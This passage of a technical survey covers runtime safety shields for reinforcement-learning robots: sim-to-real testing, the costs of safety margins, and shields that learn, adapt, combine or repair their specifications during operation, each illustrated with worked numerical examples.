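The "Lab" stage was also simulated, despite its name. The researchers used 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts, kept the shield on, and stopped changing the networks. They adjusted only the distribution of a random input that makes the policy choose different routes. This restriction allowed them to apply a PAC-Bayes bound, a statistical guarantee for new rooms from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

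true success rate ≥ average in training − √[ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ],

where N is the number of Lab rooms and KL measures how far the distribution has moved since the Sim stage. With δ = 0.01 and no movement at all, the formula subtracts about 6.6 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and 19.5 for 100. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version.

In the "Real" stage, the robot made three runs in each of ten places in a university building. The researchers compared their policy with an unshielded one trained with the same kind of bound, and with SQRL, an earlier method that learns the probability of a collision and rejects risky actions.

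| | Reachability-based shield | SQRL | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed rate of runs without a collision | 70.8% | none | 30.4% |
| Simulated runs without a collision | 79.4% | 71.3% | 36.7% |
| Physical runs without a collision | 26 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Physical runs that reached the target | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The shield clearly reduced collisions compared with no shield. Its advantage over SQRL is less certain, since a difference as large as 4 collisions against 10 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The physical results are consistent with the guarantee but are only weak evidence for it. Four collisions in 30 runs give a 95% upper bound of about 28% on the collision rate, just below the guaranteed 29.2%. This calculation treats the three runs in each room as independent. The guarantee assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution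 as the Lab rooms, but the researchers picked ten rooms of similar difficulty.

An experiment within the simulator shows the effect of changed dynamics more directly. In three Lab settings with simple rooms, Hsu and colleagues found that skipping the Sim stage increased violations by 60%, 11% and 65%. If these figures follow the order in which the paper lists the settings, the 11% increase occurred where the robot had to drive and turn faster than in Sim, which would mean that the pretrained shield helped least where the robot's motion had changed most.

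### What a transfer test has to record

A robot may drive safely after transfer because its shield is good, its policy is good or its route is easy. To test the shield itself, researchers need to run it in simulation and on the robot with the same threshold and margins. If they retune it on the robot, the result applies to the retuned shield, not the one they tested in simulation.

They also need to log every step at which the robot does something the abstraction doesn't allow. For a brake failure, the entry would include the predicted speed, the measured speed and conditions such as the battery voltage. One entry refutes the simulator's abstraction, and two in a row refute the assumption behind the six-cell rule.

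The third requirement is a comparison of intervention rates, which are hard to interpret without the log. If the shield intervenes in 2% of decisions in simulation and 4% on the robot, the policy may be proposing more unsafe actions because it reaches unfamiliar states, or a noisy sensor reading may be jumping between two and three free cells. A lower rate on the robot isn't necessarily an improvement, since a sensor that overestimates distances also makes the shield intervene less. Detecting a change from 2% to 4% takes roughly 1,100 independent decisions in each setting, or under ten minutes of driving at two decisions a second. A real test would need longer because neighbouring decisions are rarely independent.

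Hsu and colleagues meet the first requirement, except in an extra trial with a different threshold in one room. Their maps mark where the shield intervened, but the main results don't compare the intervention rate on the robot with the rate in simulation. Their shield has no finite abstraction, so departures from one can't be measured. The nearest equivalent would be to compare predicted clearance with actual clearance, but the robot's position estimates were so inaccurate in places that some recorded paths run through obstacles.

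The F1/10 experiment of Narasimhan and colleagues doesn't meet all three requirements either. Its shield used delays measured on the car's own network, so the drives don't test transfer from simulation. The Virginia Tech thesis on delayed steering has a suitable design, since it used both a simulator and a small truck, but it reports success in both rather than a comparison of intervention rates. Other studies may meet all three requirements, but the ones discussed here don't establish that an automaton-based shield computed for a simulator stays valid on a robot.

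### What a margin costs

If the corridor robot starts from rest 20 cells from the wall and has to stop one cell short of it, it needs 11 moves with the simulator's shield. With the shield computed from the game that includes brake failures, it needs 12, provided no brake fails on the way, so the protection adds half a second. If the robot starts five cells away, it needs four moves instead of three, because it never has the six free cells that this second shield requires for speed 2. In an office where the next obstacle is always less than three metres away, the second shield would halve the robot's top speed.

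The measured effect on performance varies as widely. In a grid world tested by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the robot collected 37% less treasure when its shield allowed for a three-step delay. In realistic simulated rooms, Hsu and colleagues tried thresholds of −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15, which correspond to margins of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres if the distances are in metres. The success rates were 67.8%, 78.6% and 76.2% respectively. A wider margin can therefore improve performance when collisions end the run.

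With a learned shield, too wide a margin can lead to a crash. In one simulated run with the widest margin, the robot avoided the first obstacle, but the backup policy then steered it away from the target and towards a wall, where it couldn't escape. A correct automaton-based shield can't lead to a crash within its model, but margins that are too wide can shrink its winning region until the robot can't reach its goal.

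The shield also interfered with the task on the physical robot. In one of the ten rooms, the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the centre, and all three runs ended before it reached the target. Changing the threshold from −0.10 to −0.05 let the robot reach it. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the threshold should adapt to the surroundings while the robot operates.

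## Shields that change during operation

A shield can become outdated because its model proves wrong or its rule changes. If the model is wrong, for instance because the floor is more slippery than the designer assumed, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. If only the rule has changed, for instance because the robot has discovered an obstacle that it now has to avoid, the old shield still enforces the old rule, so the robot can keep using it for a while.

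A fixed robust shield allows for every case in advance, which makes it cautious. The methods below start with less information and update the shield while the robot learns or works.

### Learning the model from violations

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* presents a shield that needs no model from the designer, only the rule and a way to sort observations into a finite list. While the agent trains, a program repeats these steps:

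1. It stores all episodes in a tree, where episodes that begin the same way share a branch.
2. It merges points in the tree whose recorded futures are compatible, which turns the tree into a smaller automaton.
3. It solves the safety game on this automaton and treats every action that the agent hasn't tried as safe.
4. It installs the new shield, and the agent continues exploring.

Because untried actions count as safe, the agent has to break the rule before the shield can help. Suppose the corridor robot accelerates at (2, 1) and arrives in the trap at (0, 2). The shield can't block that acceleration until the robot has crashed from the trap twice, once while braking and once while holding its speed. Without merging, the shield would need two more crashes for every other route to (2, 1), because each route is a separate branch.

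A wrong merge can make a harmless action look dangerous. The standard algorithm merges two points unless their records contradict each other, and early in training there are too few records to reveal many contradictions. The researchers therefore also require the two points to share a long enough sequence of identical actions and results.

The researchers tested the method on seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per task. In a 5-by-5 grid with a second robot moving at random, the average number of training episodes with a violation fell from 6,996 without a shield to 5,623 with one. In a car-racing game, it fell by about 77%. In the grid, the final policies trained with a shield avoided violations in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without one. The researchers suspect that the shield blocked useful actions because they resembled harmful ones.

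The safety theorem applies once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. The learner will eventually collect enough data for this if it keeps trying every permitted action and its episodes are long enough to reach every state. The guarantee holds only "in the limit", with no bound on the number of earlier violations. The method also assumes that the robot's action and the environment's observed move together determine what happens next, so an unobserved wheel slip would violate this assumption.

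Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, allow for such randomness by learning an MDP. Their program counts how often each outcome follows each action, and merges two points if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their futures. For each action, it then computes the highest achievable probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps. The shield blocks an action if this probability is less than λ times that of the safest action. If λ is 0.9 and the safest action has a probability of 0.8, the shield blocks any action with a probability below 0.72.

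The first model has a single state, and the first shield permits every action. The agent trains with each shield for a set number of episodes, and then the program learns a new MDP from all the data so far. In tests with a Q-learner in slippery grid worlds, the shields prevented many violations as the models improved, but the method can't prevent violations that it has no data to predict.

Rare events are a particular problem, because a model learned from a few moves without a slip would not include slipping. Tappler and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Pranger and others, that also recomputes its shield at regular intervals but starts from a known list of possible transitions and learns only their probabilities. The designer can therefore include slipping in the list from the start.

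### Filling in the numbers in a proof

A robot can improve its model without crashing if the designer knows the equations of motion and lacks only some physical parameters. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, leave these parameters as symbols in the safety proof and estimate bounds on them while the system runs. Their safety filter comes from a theorem prover, like Fulton and Platzer's monitors, and doesn't use an automaton.

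In one example, a train has to stop before a fixed point. If its controller commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ. The unknown θ could describe the strength of the brakes, and φ could describe a constant slope. The filter uses a lower bound θ_min and an upper bound φ_max. If B is the strongest braking command and v is the speed, the train can certainly stop within

v² / (2(θ_min B − φ_max)).

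Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. With θ_min = 0.6 and φ_max = 0.1, the filter has to allow 400 metres for stopping. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the filter has to allow only 235 metres, so the train can brake later.

The program estimates θ by comparing accelerations measured under two different commands. It subtracts one measurement from the other, which cancels the constant φ, and divides the result by the difference between the commands. Each measurement contains noise, so the program combines many pairs and allows for the remaining uncertainty. The designer must prove that each formula for a bound is valid.

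The method can also handle parameters that vary from place to place. In another example, the train runs on a track with an unknown slope, but the designer knows how quickly the slope's effect can change. If that effect is at most 0.1 metres per second squared at one point and can change by at most 0.001 per metre, the bound 50 metres further on is 0.15. Measurements therefore become less useful as the train moves away from where it took them.

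The guarantee is probabilistic because noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound. Feng and colleagues also let a learner decide how to use the allowance for such errors. The guarantee still holds only if the equations are correct. If the brakes overheat and lose strength, for example, θ is no longer constant, and bounds based on earlier measurements may be too optimistic.

### Combining shields for new obstacles

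A robot exploring an unknown building may need a new rule whenever it discovers an obstacle, even if it has a perfect model of its own motion. Computing a shield in advance for every arrangement of obstacles is impractical, because if the robot can see 400 cells, each either empty or blocked, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) computes one shield for each cell, 400 in total. When the robot discovers obstacles, a program selects the corresponding shields and keeps only the actions that all of them permit.

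This can leave states with no permitted action. Suppose a vehicle that can't stop is heading for a gap between two pillars that is too narrow for it. The shield for the left pillar permits only a swerve to the right, and the shield for the right pillar permits only a swerve to the left. The program removes this state, then every action that could lead to it, and continues backwards as in an ordinary safety game.

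The result is the same shield as a full recomputation would produce from the same abstraction, because any action that is safe with both pillars is also safe with each one separately. The program finds it faster because the separate shields have already ruled out many actions.

Corsi and colleagues tested this with a simulated wheeled vehicle that could see one unit of distance in each direction. On an ordinary PC, preparation took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 minutes with the finest. They then ran 70 random navigation problems with each grid. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than recomputing it. The vehicle never collided with anything, consistent with the proof.

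### Goals that must eventually be met

*Follow the STARs* extends shielding to "liveness" goals, which require something to happen eventually, such as a robot delivering a parcel. The shields described so far can only prevent unwanted events, such as the robot dropping the parcel. The paper's Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs) work with fully trained policies that choose each action at random from a probability distribution.

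Before the robot starts, a program solves a game and sorts the important actions into three types:

- Unsafe actions, which the robot must never take.
- Actions that the robot may take only finitely often. If a robot must eventually stay in its loading bay, for example, it has to stop leaving the bay at some point.
- Groups of actions that lead towards a goal. If the robot keeps returning to places where a group is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

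The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. Each time the robot takes an action of a second type, the shield lowers the probability of that action. Each time the robot could take an action from a goal group but does not, the shield raises the probability of the actions in that group.

Suppose a robot repeatedly passes a junction, where its policy turns towards the charger with probability 0.2 and continues working with probability 0.8. After n passes without a turn, the shield adds γn to the probability of turning, where γ is the enforcement parameter, and rescales both probabilities to sum to 1. If γ is 0.1, the probability of turning after ten passes without a turn is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. The shield also removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot has to turn after 70 passes without a turn, or after seven if γ is raised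 to 1.

An operator can raise γ when the battery is low, but "eventually" isn't a deadline, and the battery may run out first.

In the FactoryBot grids, higher values of γ made the robot visit its goal more often but reduced its reward. For the cooking game Overcooked-AI, the program handled game graphs with up to 2.2 million states, and the computation before deployment took about an hour.

The researchers also trained a simulated lunar lander to land safely anywhere, then used STARs to guide it to a landing pad. It landed on the pad in 87% of 200 runs, compared with 10.5% without a shield and 31% with a shield that enforced only safety. These results have no formal guarantee because the shield's model was a grid of positions that left out most of the lander's physics.

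An operator can add goals while the robot runs, and the program combines the lists of actions for the old and new goals without retraining the policy. If an actuator fails permanently, the program marks the affected actions as unsafe and resolves any conflicts this causes. If an action is temporarily unavailable, the program leaves it out until it is available again.

### Repairing a broken assumption

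When a classical shield's abstraction fails, the shield enters the paradise state and permits every action. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) instead repair the specification when this happens. They write the specification in GR(1), a restricted form of linear temporal logic (LTL) for stating what the system must guarantee if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. Solving a GR(1) game takes polynomial time, whereas the time for full LTL can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

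Their main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run one step after the water gets too high, but it must be off one step after methane appears, since running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict. The repair then works as follows:

1. A checker detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent.
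2. A learning program finds a weaker assumption that fits what happened. Here it can simply remove the claim that high water and methane never occur together.
3. A solver checks whether the system can still satisfy its original rules. If it can, the solver computes a new shield.
4. If it can't, the solver finds a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses this example to weaken a rule, and may need several examples before the system can satisfy the rules again.

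In the mine, the pump must run under the repaired rule when the water is high and there is no methane. Someone has to decide that an explosion is worse than a flood, because weakening the methane rule instead would be just as valid logically.

In tests with ten differently seeded deep Q-networks, every evaluation episode with the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired rules. No episode did with a fixed shield that let the agent choose freely when the rules conflicted. An episode could satisfy the repaired rules without meeting the original requirement to pump whenever the water was high. Average reward was only slightly lower with the adaptive shield (−765) than with the fixed one (−747).

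Assumptions that something will eventually happen are harder to check. To guarantee that high water eventually goes down, Georgescu and colleagues must assume that the methane repeatedly clears for two consecutive steps. No finite wait can prove this assumption false, so the checker can only warn an engineer that the methane hasn't cleared for a long time.

### Switching without stranding the robot

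Suppose the corridor robot is at (1, 2) when its shield changes from the dry-floor version to the worst-case version for a slippery floor. The old shield allowed this state, but the new shield's winning region excludes it, so the new shield, though correct, comes too late to guarantee the robot's safety.

The methods deal with this risk in different ways:

| Method | What protects the robot during a switch | When the protection fails |
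|---|---|---|
| Learned automata | only a model that already covers the real behaviour | when the robot meets behaviour missing from the model |
| Parametric proofs | better bounds never make a safe state unsafe | when a bound is wrong or a supposedly constant parameter changes |
| Combined shields | the old shield stays on until the robot is in the new winning region | when an obstacle moves |
| STARs | the robot must be in the combined winning region when the goal is added | when the robot can't reach the new goal from where it is |
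| GR(1) repair | the program weakens rules that the system can no longer satisfy | when the physical danger remains despite the weaker rule |

Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle, which makes it safe to keep the old shield. Each shield can therefore keep the robot inside the area it could see when the program computed that shield. Suppose a vehicle needs this whole area to turn round, and its next move reveals an obstacle near the edge. The shield for the new view may have no safe action, but the vehicle can still complete the turn under the old one. The program switches to the new shield only when the vehicle is inside that shield's winning region. The safety proof assumes that obstacles are stationary, so it may not hold if a person walks into the area. In some simulations, the vehicle also got stuck.

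This solution wouldn't help the corridor robot, because its old shield was computed for the wrong floor. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with cautious bounds and relaxing them as evidence accumulates. They require that new evidence never cause a state considered safe to be reclassified as unsafe. Switching from the slippery-floor shield to the dry-floor shield then can't strand the robot, provided the evidence for a dry floor is correct.

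*Follow the STARs* instead relies on many robots' ability to retrace their paths. Such a robot can usually reach a new goal from any safe position, so adding the goal doesn't shrink the winning region. The paper notes that this assumption is common in robotics. It would fail for a robot that has driven down a ledge it can't climb.

Georgescu and colleagues state that the repaired winning region always contains the current state. Their second experiment shows why this may not be enough for physical safety. They modified the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before it runs out of oxygen. The submarine can rise 4 units per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92. At first it uses one unit of oxygen per step, but the rate doubles when 48 units are left. Surfacing from the bottom then takes 46 of those units, so the submarine can still reach the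 surface in time.

In the evaluation, the submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode with the original shield and never with the adaptive one. The researchers made the rate double at 48 units of oxygen so that the repair wouldn't have to weaken the rule. The original shield could have allowed the submarine to be at the bottom with 40 units left, since that was enough at the original rate. If the rate had doubled then, the oxygen would have lasted only 20 of the 23 steps. A repair could have restored logical consistency by weakening the rule, but the submarine would still have run out of oxygen.

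### Learning while the shield changes

The convergence proof holds only while the shield stays the same. If a new shield starts blocking "accelerate" at (2, 1), the values the robot has learned may be wrong.

Three of the methods avoid this problem by changing the shield only after training. Corsi and colleagues apply their shields to finished policies, as do the STARs researchers. Georgescu and colleagues use a shield during training, but the assumptions break only in the evaluation. The drawback is that the policy hasn't learned to work under the new conditions. In Seaquest, the average reward with the adaptive shield fell from 225 in training to 59 in the evaluation, partly because faster oxygen loss made the game harder. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that restoring performance might require retraining.

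A shield based on a learned model has to change during training. Tappler and colleagues keep each shield fixed for a set number of episodes, so the environment stays stable for a while, though perhaps not long enough for the learner to converge. If the model eventually stops changing, the convergence argument can apply from then on. Table-based Q-learning can recover from wrong early values if it keeps exploring and its learning rate hasn't become too small.

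A deep Q-network reuses stored experience, which can become outdated when the shield changes. With a post-posed shield that credits the proposed action, an old record may pair "accelerate" with the result of a correction that the new shield no longer makes. A designer could delete such records after a switch. For a filter like that of Feng and colleagues, the designer could also include the current bounds in the learner's observation, so that the policy can learn to drive faster when the bounds are tighter.

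### Updating a shield on a moving robot

The tests described here all took place in simulation, and the train example is a calculation. The shield's update time would matter more on a physical robot, because the robot keeps moving during the update.

Corsi and colleagues' vehicle makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, but updating its shield can take seconds. At its top speed of 0.4 units per second, it would travel 0.8 units during a two-second update, most of the distance it can see ahead. If the obstacles don't move, it could safely continue with the old shield. But that shield would keep it inside the previously visible area, so it might have to slow down or turn back.

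GR(1) repair can't use the old shield in the same way, because the broken assumption has invalidated it. The method pauses the agent during the repair, so the robot needs a safe way to wait. A quadrotor's ability to hover, for example, may depend on the assumption that failed.
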